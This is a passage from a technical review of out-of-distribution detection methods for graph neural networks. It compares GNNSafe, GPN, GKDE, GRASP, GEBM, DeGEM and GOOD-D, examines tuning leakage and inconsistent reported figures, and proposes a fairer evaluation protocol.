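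GPN's results on Coauthor CS are harder to explain, because the GNNSafe paper gives conflicting figures. For mixed features and withheld classes, the AUROCs in its appendix are 9 to 10 points higher than those in its main table, while the result for random links is the same in both. Wang and colleagues report an average of 69.9% for GPN on this dataset, which matches the average from the appendix rather than the 63.6% from the main table.

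A copying error is one possible explanation, because the same main table probably contains another. For the energy score with OOD exposure on Amazon Photo, the table lists 98.55% for mixed features and 97.35% for withheld classes. These are exactly GNNSafe's scores, and the appendix lists 98.68% and 96.61% instead.

Such uncertainties also affect later papers that reuse the scores. Yang and colleagues state that they took the scores for GPN and GKDE from Wu and colleagues, but they also report scores for both methods on Citeseer and PubMed, which Wu and colleagues did not use. Those scores must come from other experiments, and the paper doesn't describe how the two methods were set up or tuned for them.

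### Tuning, and how it can leak the answer

For GNNSafe, Wu and colleagues searched over only three learning rates. They trained each run for 200 rounds and kept the round with the lowest classification loss on ID validation nodes, a choice that used no information about OOD nodes. GNNSafe++ had up to 108 combinations of learning rate, two margins and loss weight. Yang and colleagues searched over 25 combinations of NODESAFE's two extra weights. The extent of the "fine-tuning" of GPN and GKDE is unpublished, so readers can't tell whether those methods were tuned as thoroughly.

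Tuning leaks information when researchers choose settings by their scores on the same kind of OOD node that they later test on. Stadler and colleagues studied GPN's settings on CoraML and ogbn-Arxiv. For CoraML, they reported how well GPN detected withheld classes and noisy features on validation nodes. The test used different nodes with the same types of shift.

The leak seems to have been small for GPN's numerical settings. In each of the published CoraML comparisons (latent dimension, number of flow layers, teleport probability and certainty budget), the value GPN uses has the highest classification accuracy. Some rejected values detected OOD nodes better. For example, using 16 flow layers instead of 10 raised the AUROC for random zeros and ones from 84.7% to 94.1%. The choice to average counts instead of their logarithms is an exception, because accuracy alone would have favoured the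 logarithms.

GKDE had the opposite problem in that comparison. Stadler and colleagues used one weight for both tasks, so they tested GKDE on OOD detection with a setting meant for finding misclassified nodes. They ran a small hyperparameter search only on ogbn-Arxiv, and it led to a weight of 0.0001 and no teacher network.

ID accuracy can also be a very poor guide to OOD detection. GOLD generates its artificial examples with a diffusion process, which adds noise in a fixed number of steps and learns to remove it. On Twitch, Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 99.5% with 600 steps, 92.0% with 800 and 17.4% with 1,000, while ID accuracy rose from 68.5% to 68.9% and then 71.2%. Someone who chose among these three settings by ID accuracy would pick 1,000 steps and get a detector that ranks most pairs of ID and OOD examples in the wrong order. A method this sensitive needs either a reliable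 default setting or some OOD examples for tuning, and a fair comparison has to count those examples as an advantage.

### Training with known OOD nodes

OOD exposure is an even larger advantage, because the training loss uses the known OOD nodes. GNNSafe++ should therefore be compared with other methods that use the same nodes. Wu and colleagues tested two such methods. Outlier exposure (OE) trains the classifier to make uncertain predictions on the known OOD nodes, and Energy FT applies the margin loss to energies without averaging them over links.

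| Method | Known OOD nodes | Twitch AUROC (%) | ogbn-Arxiv AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | No | 51.2 | 64.2 |
| GNNSafe | No | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| OE | Yes | 55.7 | 69.8 |
| Energy FT | Yes | 84.5 | 71.6 |
| GNNSafe++ | Yes | 95.4 | 74.8 |

On Twitch, exposure raised the plain energy score by 33 points, while averaging raised it by 16. Most of GNNSafe++'s 44-point lead over GPN could therefore come from the extra data. GNNSafe++ led Energy FT, which had the same data, by 11 points on Twitch and 3 on ogbn-Arxiv.

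The value of exposure also depends on how closely the known OOD nodes resemble the test nodes. On ogbn-Arxiv, these nodes are papers from 2015 and 2016, after the ID papers and before the test papers, so the model can learn from them how the vocabulary is changing. When Wang and colleagues replaced GOLD's artificial examples with the real exposure nodes, AUROC rose from 73.9% to 78.9% on ogbn-Arxiv, fell from 99.5% to 97.6% on Twitch and hardly changed on Cora.

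GPN and GKDE are not given known OOD nodes in any of these experiments. Both could use them, for instance through an extra loss that pulls the Dirichlet parameters of those nodes towards (1, …, 1). Until someone tests such versions, we can learn little from GNNSafe++'s results about whether energy scores are better than Dirichlet evidence.

### Run time and memory

Wu and colleagues report that GPN is far slower than every other method they tested. On Cora, one round of training took 10.0 seconds for GPN and 0.015 seconds for GNNSafe. Inference took 40.3 seconds for GPN and 0.015 seconds for GNNSafe.

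Stadler and colleagues, by contrast, write that the flows add a small overhead, that GPN usually converges fairly quickly, and that all the GNN-based models finished their runs in a couple of hours. At 10 seconds per round, a single run of 200 rounds on Cora would take 33 minutes, and the 100 runs behind each of their averages on the smaller datasets would take 56 hours at that rate.

The 2023 timings are odd in two other ways. GPN took longer on Cora than on Amazon Photo, which has almost three times as many nodes and one more class. Its inference also took four times as long as a round of training, although training includes a prediction step and also computes gradients. The measurement probably includes repeated passes or overhead from adapting the code. GPN needs more computation than GNNSafe because it evaluates ten flows for every class, but a factor of several hundred is a poor estimate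 of the difference.

GKDE's inference time, by contrast, looks suspiciously short at 0.015 seconds on Cora, almost the same as MSP's 0.013. That is too short for the 100 runs with dropout in the original method, so Wu and colleagues may have timed, and perhaps tested, a simpler version. They also report training time per round, which would not include the time spent computing distances beforehand.

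GPN's memory failure on ogbn-Arxiv is more believable. Suppose the model processes all 169,343 papers at once, with 16 latent numbers per paper. One copy of those vectors takes about 11 megabytes, and 40 classes with ten flows each need 400 copies, or 4.3 gigabytes. Training has to keep several intermediate results per flow to compute gradients, which could exhaust a 24-gigabyte card. Stadler and colleagues allowed 64 gigabytes and report that the GNN-based models needed much less. Wang and colleagues measured about 3.4 gigabytes for GNNSafe on this dataset. Processing the classes one at a time, or recomputing intermediate results, would reduce GPN's memory use but make it slower.

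### What a fair protocol would require

The first experiments should run each method in its original form, which means an MLP and two separate scores for GPN, and the full network with a weight of 0.1 for GKDE. A second set should compare methods that share an encoder. GNNSafe and GPN could both use an MLP followed by averaging, and GNNSafe and GKDE could both use a GCN. Running GNNSafe with both encoders would connect the two comparisons. If GPN did best in the first experiments but lost to GNNSafe when both used an MLP, its density estimate probably would not explain its earlier success.

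Every method should have the same number of tuning trials, say 30 settings per dataset, and the same rule for choosing among them. The simplest rule is classification loss on ID validation nodes. If the rule uses OOD nodes, all methods should use the same ones, drawn from a class that is not in the test set. On Cora, researchers could train on four subjects, tune on a fifth and test on the other two.

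A detector can look worse merely because its classifier trained badly, so the compared methods should also have similar in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Researchers could compare settings whose validation accuracies are within one point of each other, and separately report the best detector for each method. On Amazon Photo, GPN's accuracy was 90.1% and GNNSafe's was 95.8%, a gap that would have called for more tuning under this rule.

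The methods should also use the same labelled nodes and withheld classes in every repetition, so that researchers can compare them split by split. Ten splits with several random initializations each, as in the GPN experiments, would be a reasonable minimum, with new classes withheld in some splits. The reported spread should measure variation across these repetitions. Wang and colleagues give GOLD's accuracy on Cora as 81.7 ± 7.9%, but most of that spread comes from averaging three tests, two with seven known subjects and one with three.

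Timings should come from the same hardware and cover the whole procedure, including GKDE's distances, GPN's warm-up rounds and the runs spent on tuning.

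## When does averaging scores over neighbours help, and when does it harm?

Averaging helps when most of a node's neighbours share its status as ID or OOD, because errors in the individual scores then partly cancel. It harms detection when many links join ID nodes to OOD nodes, because it pulls the two groups' scores together and makes the groups harder to tell apart.

### Six nodes linked in two ways

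Suppose three ID nodes have energies of −5, −5 and −2, and three OOD nodes have energies of −1, −1 and −4. The ID node at −2 and the OOD node at −4 are in the wrong order. The other eight ID–OOD pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%.

Suppose the three ID nodes are now linked to one another, and so are the three OOD nodes. In GNNSafe's averaging, each node's new energy is half its own energy plus half its neighbours' average. After one step, the ID energies are −4.25, −4.25 and −3.5, and the OOD energies are −1.75, −1.75 and −2.5, so all nine ID–OOD pairs are in the right order.

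If each ID node instead links only to the three OOD nodes, the same step gives ID energies of −3.5, −3.5 and −2, and OOD energies of −2.5, −2.5 and −4. Both groups now have a mean of −3, and the AUROC has fallen to 44%.

Most graphs lie between these two. Let s be the share of a node's neighbours that have its own status, and a the weight that a node's own energy keeps. If s is the same for every node, one step multiplies the gap between the groups' mean energies by

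a + (1 − a)(2s − 1)

With a = 0.5, this equals s. Averaging also shrinks the random errors. If a node has four neighbours and the errors are independent and of equal size, their standard deviation falls to 56% of its original value. The table shows the net effect when the groups start one standard deviation apart, which gives an AUROC of 76% before averaging if the energies are normally distributed.

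| Share of neighbours with the same status | Gap that remains | AUROC after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 75% | 75% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 74% |
| 25% | 25% | 62% |
| 0% | 0% | 50% |

The break-even share is 56% with four neighbours and 71% with only one, because a single extra score cancels less of the error. Real benefits are probably smaller than in the table. A GCN has already mixed the features of linked nodes, so their errors tend to be similar and cancel less.

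Wu and colleagues expected averaging to widen the energy gap between ID and OOD nodes, because linked nodes influence one another when the data are generated. In this calculation, the gap between the means never grows, and averaging helps only by reducing the spread.

The GNNSafe results on Cora fit the calculation. When the OOD nodes formed a separate graph with random links, so that s was 100%, averaging raised the AUROC of the energy score from 71.7% to 87.5%. When the OOD nodes came from withheld classes, and some links crossed between the groups, averaging raised it only from 91.4% to 92.8%.

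The calculation may also explain why AUROC on Cora first rose and then fell with more steps. If 90% of neighbours share a node's status, eight steps leave 43% of the original gap and 64 steps leave about 0.1%. The errors shrink quickly at first, then more slowly because later steps mostly average the same nodes again.

### A condition for averaging to help

In *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2024) use a random graph model to derive when averaging is likely to help. Two nodes that are both ID or both OOD are linked with probability p_same, and an ID node and an OOD node are linked with probability p_cross. Averaging is likely to help when p_same is much larger than p_cross. It is likely to be useless or harmful when the two are about equal or p_cross is larger.

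The formal version compares N ID test nodes with N OOD test nodes. It measures separation by the difference between the two groups' mean scores, and requires that the ID group starts with the higher mean, as it does for MSP. If

p_same − p_cross > 1/N

then, with high probability, propagation leaves the separation no more than a small amount below its starting value. Multiplying both sides by N makes the condition easier to interpret: on average, a node must have at least one more neighbour of its own status than of the other.

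The theorem is less informative about GNNSafe than it seems, because the theorem adds up the neighbours' scores instead of averaging them. If a node has six neighbours of its own status and three of the other, adding the scores triples the gap between the groups. Averaging divides this by nine, which leaves a third of the original gap. The theorem also ignores the spread of the scores, which matters for AUROC. The balance between same-status and other-status neighbours is still the right quantity to look at, but the threshold of one extra neighbour does not carry over to averaged scores.

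A user cannot check the condition directly because it depends on which test nodes are OOD. Class homophily among labelled nodes is only a rough guide.

### GRASP: adding links between labelled nodes

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy called GRASP, for graph-augmented score propagation. It leaves the trained classifier alone and adds links to the graph before averaging:

1. Take the 5% of unlabelled nodes with the highest MSP as probably ID and the 5% with the lowest as probably OOD.
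2. For each labelled node, count its links to the first group and divide by one plus its links to the second.
3. Select the half of the labelled nodes with the highest ratios, and link every pair of them.
4. Average the MSP scores over the enlarged graph eight times.

The labelled nodes are certain to be ID, so the new links never join an ID node to an OOD node. According to a second theorem, the new links increase the separation after two steps if the selected nodes have more links to ID test nodes than to OOD test nodes. Reddit2, a network of forum posts, has about 33,000 labelled nodes, and linking half of them to each other adds around 136 million links. The program never has to store these links, because each selected node receives the same sum of scores.

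The table gives AUROC in per cent for withheld classes. A dash means that GPN ran out of memory.

| Dataset | MSP | Energy | GNNSafe | GPN | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.6 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 82.9 | 93.5 |
| Amazon Photo | 89.3 | 90.3 | 96.3 | 82.6 | 96.7 |
| Coauthor CS | 94.3 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 93.8 | 97.8 |
| Chameleon | 58.0 | 59.2 | 50.4 | 68.2 | 76.9 |
| Squirrel | 48.5 | 45.1 | 35.9 | 48.4 | 61.1 |
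| Reddit2 | 46.6 | 44.1 | 32.0 | – | 98.5 |
| ogbn-products | 70.2 | 68.1 | 85.7 | – | 93.8 |
| ArXiv, by year | 47.2 | 51.4 | 35.3 | 51.0 | 81.2 |
| Patents | 47.0 | 46.0 | 27.4 | – | 72.1 |
| Wiki | 54.7 | 29.0 | 60.3 | – | 78.0 |

Going from the energy column to the GNNSafe column, plain averaging raised the score on Cora, Amazon Photo and ogbn-products (a large network of Amazon products) and made almost no difference on Coauthor CS. It lowered the score on the heterophilic datasets Chameleon, Squirrel, ArXiv and Patents. GNNSafe's scores on those four match the ones in *Credal Graph Neural Networks* to one decimal place, so the two papers may not provide independent evidence.

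Heterophily does not explain every row. Averaging lowered AUROC by 12 points on Reddit2, which is homophilic, and raised it by 31 points on Wiki, which is heterophilic. In the calculation above, links between ID and OOD nodes can shrink the gap between the groups' mean energies to zero, but with a = 0.5 they cannot reverse it. These links alone are therefore unlikely to explain an AUROC as low as GNNSafe's 27.4% on Patents. Before averaging, the energy score's AUROC was already slightly below 50% on Patents and Reddit2. Averaging may have made the ranking worse by reducing the noise around a difference in the wrong direction.

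GRASP came first on all ten datasets. Ma and colleagues varied the selection rule on the first five, where the average AUROC was 85.2% with the best half of the labelled nodes, 81.2% with a random half and 77.8% with the worst half. MSP without averaging over neighbours reached 74.9%. Much of the gain therefore comes from linking labelled nodes, even when they are chosen at random. Adding links directly to the test nodes that looked most like ID or OOD gave only 65.9%, because the links reinforced wrong guesses.

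The Reddit2 result suggests a second mechanism. An MSP with an AUROC of 46.6% contains little usable information about test nodes, so averaging it should not raise the AUROC to 98.5%. But a trained classifier is usually confident about its own labelled nodes, and GRASP spreads their high scores to nearby nodes. GRASP may therefore partly measure closeness to labelled nodes, as GKDE does, though this is an inference. If so, it would share GKDE's weakness on new papers that cite labelled ones.

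GRASP also needs a batch of test nodes, from which it takes the top and bottom 5%. If the batch contains no OOD nodes, the bottom 5% are difficult ID nodes, and the ratios in step 2 become less meaningful.

### TextTopoOOD: the same rule helps on Cora and fails on Arxiv

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Meets Topology*, built a benchmark called TextTopoOOD from 11 networks whose nodes have texts, such as abstracts, product reviews or forum posts. A small language model turns each text into 384 numbers, which serve as the node's features. The benchmark has four scenarios:

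- **Attributes:** replace words with synonyms or antonyms and add typing errors, or mix a node's features with those of two random nodes.
- **Structure:** rewire the links at random, link nodes according to the similarity of their texts, or exchange texts between nodes.
- **Labels:** withhold classes chosen at random, or classes that a language model considers similar or dissimilar to the rest.
- **Domain:** split the data by a natural property. On Arxiv, papers up to 2015 are ID and papers from three later periods are OOD.

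The classifier is trained inductively, without the shifted data. The AUROC for each network is a mean over scenarios. Compared with the plain energy score, GNNSafe with three steps of averaging over neighbours raised AUROC from 81.6% to 88.5% on Cora but lowered it from 77.0% to 37.1% on Arxiv. Averaging over neighbours raised AUROC on six networks and lowered it on Arxiv and all four shopping networks, although FPR95 improved on three of the shopping networks.

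These averages combine very different results. The table gives the AUROC of the energy score in per cent, before and after averaging.

| Shift | Cora | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed features, medium | 89.1 → 93.4 | 79.6 → 46.1 |
| Synonyms | 85.4 → 91.5 | 85.1 → 50.2 |
| Rewired links, mild | 74.0 → 81.5 | 95.6 → 9.9 |
| Rewired links, strong | 84.2 → 97.0 | 99.9 → 18.6 |
| Links by text similarity, medium | 82.2 → 96.1 | 97.5 → 16.7 |
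| Texts exchanged between classes | 90.5 → 96.2 | 64.3 → 34.2 |
| Classes withheld at random | 87.2 → 90.3 | – |
| Latest papers | – | 65.1 → 75.5 |

On Arxiv, averaging failed on the synthetic shifts but helped on the natural shift, which consists of the latest papers. The 10-point gain there agrees with the improvement Wu and colleagues found for later papers. Synthetic shifts make up 14 of the 17 Arxiv tests, so the average of 37.1% is a poor guide to how GNNSafe would do on new papers.

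The rewired graph is a separate copy, so averaging never mixes ID scores with OOD scores. Links between ID and OOD nodes therefore cannot explain the energy score's drop from 95.6% to 9.9%. TNT-OOD, the detector that Wang and colleagues propose, adds a measure of how well a node's text fits its neighbourhood. Its average on Arxiv also fell, from 78.0% to 47.7%, when they spread its scores over the links.

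One possible cause is how the program treats papers without neighbours. GNNSafe averages energies over neighbours, and a program may use zero as the average when there are none. Energies are usually negative, so a paper at −10 would then rise to −1.25 after three steps and look OOD. This could affect many papers if the program followed each citation in one direction only. The benchmark lists 1,166,243 links for Arxiv, and because that number is odd, the list cannot include every link in both directions. Two of the four shopping networks also have odd counts. Cora's count of 10,556 is about twice the number of its citations, which suggests that its links are listed in both directions.

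This explanation would fit all three patterns on Arxiv. When the ID and OOD graphs have identical links, missing neighbours add the same noise to both and push the AUROC towards 50%, as happened with synonyms. A randomly rewired graph probably has fewer papers without incoming links, so its papers would keep their low energies and look more familiar than the ID papers. The latest papers have had little time to be cited, so their energies would rise, which helps detection. The explanation is still an inference, but rerunning the test with all links in both directions would settle it.

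On Cora, averaging helped least when the OOD nodes came from withheld classes, the only test there in which ID and OOD nodes are linked to each other. The three choices of withheld classes gave changes of +3.1, −2.4 and +2.3 points. The gain was 7.4 points with mildly rewired links and reached 19.8 points with links based on text similarity.

### Very low energies far from the training data

Averaging can also spread an error that is too large to cancel. For inputs far from the training data, logits can grow without limit, so the energy can become extremely low. Suppose a node with noisy features has an energy of −100. A neighbour at −4 has three other neighbours, also at −4. After one step, its energy is

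0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−100 − 4 − 4 − 4)/4 = −16

Even if the neighbour is OOD, it now looks far more familiar than an ordinary ID node. Yang and colleagues designed NODESAFE to limit such extreme scores.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues trace the problem to the energy itself. They prove that an energy computed from logits defines no valid density over a network's hidden representations. Let v be the representation that feeds the last layer. The logit of class y is w_y·v + b_y, and the density at v would be proportional to the sum of the exponentiated logits. A valid density must have a finite integral over all v. If w_y isn't zero, the logit of class y is positive on half of the space, so its exponential is above 1 there. If w_y is zero, the exponential is the same positive number everywhere. Either way, the exponential is at least some positive constant over an infinite volume, so the integral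 is infinite.

Their correction fits a Gaussian to the representations of each class's labelled nodes and adds a penalty for distance from it:

Ê(v, y) = −(w_y·v + b_y) − γ log N(v; μ_y, Σ_y)

N is the Gaussian density with mean μ_y and covariance matrix Σ_y, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Far from the mean, the penalty grows quadratically with distance, while the logit grows only linearly. The corrected energy therefore always rises at large enough distances, and the total becomes finite.

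For example, suppose there is one class and a single number v, with a logit of 2v, a mean of 1, a variance of 1 and γ = 1. The energy changes from −2 to −1.1 at v = 1, and from −20 to 21.4 at v = 10. The remote point, v = 10, therefore goes from looking very familiar to very unusual.

### GEBM: one score from three scales

Fuchsgruber and colleagues build this correction into GEBM, a graph energy-based model. GEBM works with an already trained GNN. It first runs the network without any links, so that each node's logits depend only on its own features. It then computes three energies from the corrected class energies Ê(y), where P stands for averaging over the links:

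- **Independent energy:** −log Σ_y exp(−Ê(y))
- **Local energy:** −log Σ_y exp(P[−Ê(y)])
- **Group energy:** −P[log Σ_y exp(−Ê(y))]

Independent energy uses no averaging and responds to unusual features in a single node. Group energy computes each node's energy and then averages over neighbours, as GNNSafe does, so it responds to clusters of unusual nodes. Local energy averages the neighbours' scores for each class before computing the energy, so it is sensitive to disagreement between neighbours.

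A simple example without the Gaussian correction shows how local and group energy differ. Suppose two neighbours have logits of (4, 0) and (0, 4), with equal weight in the average. The average logits are (2, 2), so the local energy is −2.69. Each neighbour alone has an energy of −4.02, so the group energy is −4.02. If both neighbours had logits of (4, 0), the local and group energies would both be −4.02. Disagreement between the neighbours therefore raises the local energy but not the group energy.

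GEBM combines the three with a soft maximum:

E = log(e^(E_I) + e^(E_L) + e^(E_G))

where E_I, E_L and E_G are the independent, local and group energies. One high energy is enough to make the total high. A noisy node with an independent energy of 5 gets a final score of about 5, even if its neighbourhood looks ordinary. GEBM thus gives users one score, whereas GPN's users have to choose between two.

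The experiments covered eight datasets and seven shifts. The OOD nodes and their links were absent during training. The next table gives AUROC in per cent for three datasets and four of the shifts. "Low homophily" means the OOD nodes are those whose neighbours mostly belong to other classes.

| Dataset | OOD nodes | Energy | GNNSafe | GPN | Ensemble | GEBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | Withheld classes | 89.9 | 91.6 | 88.1 | 73.9 | 91.6 |
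| CoraML | Random zeros and ones | 58.6 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 64.1 | 94.5 |
| CoraML | Gaussian noise | 25.7 | 35.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 86.4 |
| CoraML | Low homophily | 71.2 | 73.1 | 51.5 | 68.5 | 76.7 |
| Amazon Photo | Withheld classes | 75.2 | 75.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 83.6 |
| Amazon Photo | Random zeros and ones | 52.1 | 50.9 | 54.9 | 51.3 | 64.2 |
| Amazon Photo | Gaussian noise | 42.6 | 46.4 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 92.4 |
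| Amazon Photo | Low homophily | 60.0 | 60.5 | 47.0 | 65.2 | 68.3 |
| Coauthor CS | Withheld classes | 89.9 | 92.1 | 88.3 | 87.3 | 92.8 |
| Coauthor CS | Random zeros and ones | 71.6 | 63.0 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 99.5 |
| Coauthor CS | Gaussian noise | 28.8 | 36.9 | 59.9 | 60.7 | 90.0 |
| Coauthor CS | Low homophily | 60.5 | 62.4 | 45.5 | 69.1 | 69.5 |

For withheld classes, GEBM barely improved on GNNSafe on CoraML and Coauthor CS, and GPN beat both on Amazon Photo. GEBM had a large lead on noisy features. GNNSafe stayed below 50% on Gaussian noise in all three datasets, so averaging did not correct the low energies of noisy nodes. When the features were random zeros and ones, averaging made the energy score worse in every case.

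The noise results are unfair to GPN in one respect, because the GPN column contains only its score with the network. That score's results on CoraML are close to those of Stadler and colleagues. GPN's score without the network is much better on noise but worse on withheld classes. GEBM's advantage is therefore that a single score does reasonably well on both.

Tests of the separate parts show what the combination costs. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

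| Version | Withheld classes | Gaussian noise | Low homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent energy only | 79.2 | 99.7 | 63.9 |
| Local energy only | 86.9 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| Group energy only | 91.7 | 62.8 | 68.9 |
| All three, no Gaussian correction | 90.1 | 1.4 | 71.1 |
| Full GEBM | 89.7 | 89.8 | 73.1 |

Each part did best on the shift it was meant to detect, and the full method was always second or third. Without the Gaussian correction, the AUROC on Gaussian noise was 1.4%, so the correction is essential there. The fall from 99.7% to 89.8% for Gaussian noise probably comes from ordinary nodes next to noisy ones. Their local and group energies also rise, and the soft maximum raises their final scores.

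GEBM was weaker when the OOD nodes were those with the lowest PageRank. Fuchsgruber and colleagues argue that many rival methods benefit by accident in that test, because their averaging concentrates any signal on nodes with many links, however good or bad the scores are. The results also depended on the encoder. With a graph attention network instead of a GCN, GNNSafe beat GEBM on withheld classes (91.5% to 85.0%), but GEBM still did better on Gaussian noise (76.5% to 45.4%).

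GEBM also assumes homophily. On a heterophilic graph, ID nodes have neighbours of other classes, so their local energies would be high and cause false alarms. Fuchsgruber and colleagues leave such graphs to future work.

### DeGEM: learning from the links without averaging scores

Chen and colleagues designed DeGEM, a decoupled graph energy-based model, for heterophilic graphs. It trains an energy function to model the data and does not average scores over neighbours.

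To train such a function, the model has to generate its own examples. For a graph, each example would need a node's features and its links. These are hard to generate because nodes depend on one another, and because a link either exists or doesn't, so it can't be adjusted in small steps. DeGEM therefore uses a graph encoder to turn each node and its surroundings into a vector, and a separate network, the energy head, to assign an energy to that vector. The model then only has to generate vectors, which it can adjust in small steps.

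The encoder combines information from several distances, which could help on a heterophilic graph, where a node's features may differ from its neighbours' but resemble those of nodes two links away. For example, if buyers link only to sellers, the nodes two links from a buyer are other buyers. The energy head can learn that this pattern is normal, whereas a fixed average would pull the scores of buyers and sellers together.

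Chen and colleagues report that DeGEM, without OOD exposure, improves AUROC over the previous best methods by an average of 6.71% on homophilic graphs and 20.29% on heterophilic ones. The larger gain on heterophilic graphs is what we would expect if averaging was the main problem there. But DeGEM also changes how the energy is trained, so these figures don't isolate the effect of removing the averaging. Its encoder still uses the links, so an OOD node surrounded by ID nodes could get a vector that resembles theirs.

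### Which of these problems also affect GPN?

GPN averages pseudo-counts instead of energies, but links between ID and OOD nodes affect it in the same way. An OOD node with mostly ID neighbours receives their evidence. The GEBM comparison confirms this for noisy features, where GPN's score with the network was between 52% and 60%. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, GPN scored near 50% on Squirrel and on ArXiv by year, but 68.2% on Chameleon, well above GNNSafe's 50.4%.

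GPN did especially badly at finding nodes with low homophily, with AUROCs of 45.5% to 51.5%. This is probably because disagreement among a node's neighbours raises GEBM's local energy but does not reduce GPN's total evidence.

GPN should be less vulnerable to the problem of noisy nodes passing on extremely low energies, because its pseudo-counts usually fall to zero far from the training data, and a zero can only lower the neighbours' average evidence. It has less protection against overly high counts. A normalizing flow can give a very high density to a small region, so one node with a huge count could make its OOD neighbours look in-distribution. Both points are inferences from the formulas, and none of the experiments described here tests them directly.

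Two details of GPN's averaging should also protect it from problems that can affect GNNSafe. Each round adds back some of a node's original counts, so extra rounds cannot make all nodes alike. GPN's matrix also links each node to itself, so a node without neighbours still has counts to average. This self-link would prevent the suspected error on Arxiv, but TextTopoOOD does not include GPN, so this too is untested.

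## Can these methods judge whole graphs?

These methods only partly carry over to whole graphs. An energy score uses only a classifier's logits, so it works for a whole graph as well as for a node. But GNNSafe, GPN and GKDE also use the links between the nodes they score, and separate graphs have no such links.

Molecules are the usual example. Each molecule is a separate graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and the task is to decide whether a new molecule resembles those in the training set. For instance, a model trained on compounds that bind to the benzodiazepine receptor might later receive an anti-inflammatory drug. One molecule's features do not affect the prediction for another, so the task is closer to image recognition than to detecting out-of-distribution papers in a citation network.

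### From many atoms to one vector

A GNN computes a representation for each atom. A pooling step, also called a readout, then combines these into one vector for the molecule, usually by adding or averaging them. For example, if three atoms have representations (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the sum is (2, 2) and the mean is (0.67, 0.67). The classifier computes the molecule's logits from this pooled vector.

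The choice of pooling affects detection. Suppose a linear layer without a constant term computes the logits from the sum of the node vectors. A molecule with twice as many atoms of each kind, in the same surroundings, has logits twice as large. If the logits go from (2, 1) to (4, 2), the energy falls from −2.31 to −4.13, so the larger molecule looks more familiar only because of its size. Averaging avoids this, but it hides a shift that affects only size.

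### What carries over from single nodes

MSP and the plain energy score work on any graph classifier. GNNSafe's averaging cannot be applied to whole graphs such as molecules, because a molecule has no neighbouring molecules whose energies could correct its own. Averaging the energies of the atoms within one molecule would just be another form of pooling.

GPN loses its PageRank step for the same reason. It then resembles PostNet, the earlier model that treats every item as independent. A normalizing flow can estimate the density of pooled vectors as easily as that of node vectors, but the encoder has to change. GPN's encoder is an MLP that ignores edges, so without the PageRank step the model would not use the bonds at all.

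GKDE fails completely in its original form because no path connects a new molecule to a labelled one, so every new molecule has a vacuity of 1. A researcher could measure distances between pooled vectors instead of counting links, but that would be a different method.

### Five uncertainty methods for graph classifiers

*Towards OOD Detection in Graph Classification from Uncertainty Estimation Perspective* (Bazhenov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2022) tests five methods close to these adaptations. Three use the entropy of the predicted classes: a single GNN, an ensemble of GNNs, and repeated runs of one GNN with dropout. The other two, NatPostNet and NUQ, estimate densities from pooled vectors. NatPostNet is a posterior network that fits a single normalizing flow to these vectors, whereas GPN fits one per class. NUQ weights the labels of training graphs by their distance from the new graph, which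 makes it the most similar of the five to GKDE.

| Dataset | What the graphs are | Graphs | Classes | Average nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | Protein structures | 600 | 6 | 33 |
| IMDB-MULTI | Actors who appeared together | 1,500 | 3 | 13 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | Online discussions | 4,999 | 5 | 509 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | Online discussions | 11,929 | 11 | 391 |
| TRIANGLES | Artificial graphs, classed by number of triangles | 45,000 | 10 | 21 |

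They withheld each class in turn, which gives 35 detection tasks, and averaged each result over five random splits. Only ENZYMES has natural node features. In the other four datasets, every node has the same feature, so a detector can use only the links.

No method was best in every test. Bazhenov and colleagues published the AUROCs as charts without exact values, but the charts show that the ensemble and both density methods did much better on IMDB-MULTI than on ENZYMES. Epistemic uncertainty usually detected withheld classes better than aleatoric uncertainty. *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty* reports the opposite for GCN ensembles on single nodes.

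Results on TRIANGLES show why entropy alone can fail. Entropy detected the withheld graphs fairly well when they had five triangles, but much less well when they had one or ten, the two ends of the range. A plausible reason is that a graph with five triangles falls between the known classes "four" and "six", so the classifier is uncertain, while a graph with one triangle has only "two" beside it and gets that label with confidence. Yet in plots of the pooled vectors, the one-triangle graphs were easier to separate from the rest than the five-triangle graphs were, so the encoder had kept information that was lost in the class probabilities.

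### GOOD-D: detection without labels

Chemists often have many molecules but few labels for them. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *GOOD-D*, proposed a detector that needs no labels and therefore no classifier. It learns to match two descriptions of the same graph, and treats a poor match as a sign that the graph is OOD.

One description, the feature view, contains the links and the ordinary node features. The other, the structure view, contains the links and numbers describing each node's position: how many neighbours it has, and how likely a random walker is to be back at the node after one step, two steps and so on. Many other contrastive methods create a second description by deleting or changing parts of the graph. Liu, Ding and colleagues avoid this because a small change to aspirin can produce a molecule with quite different properties, and training the network to treat the two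 molecules as the same would make it less sensitive to OOD molecules.

Two separate GNNs encode the views, and summing over the nodes gives a pooled vector for each. After a further small network, the graph-level score is

ℓ = −log [ e^(sim(f, s)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sim(f, sⱼ)/τ) ]

Here f and s are the graph's own feature and structure vectors, the sⱼ are the structure vectors of the other graphs in the batch, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a constant. The full version also swaps the two views and averages the results. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a graph's feature vector has similarities of 0.1 and 0 to the structure vectors of two other graphs. The score is −1.00 if its similarity to its own structure vector is 0.9, and 0.20 if that similarity is 0.3. Because the formula includes the sⱼ, a graph's score depends partly on which other graphs are in the batch.

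GOOD-D also computes a node-level score, which applies the same formula to the nodes within one graph, and a group-level score, which measures how far the graph is from the nearest cluster of training graphs. Before summing the three scores, it subtracts each score's average on the training graphs and divides by its standard deviation.

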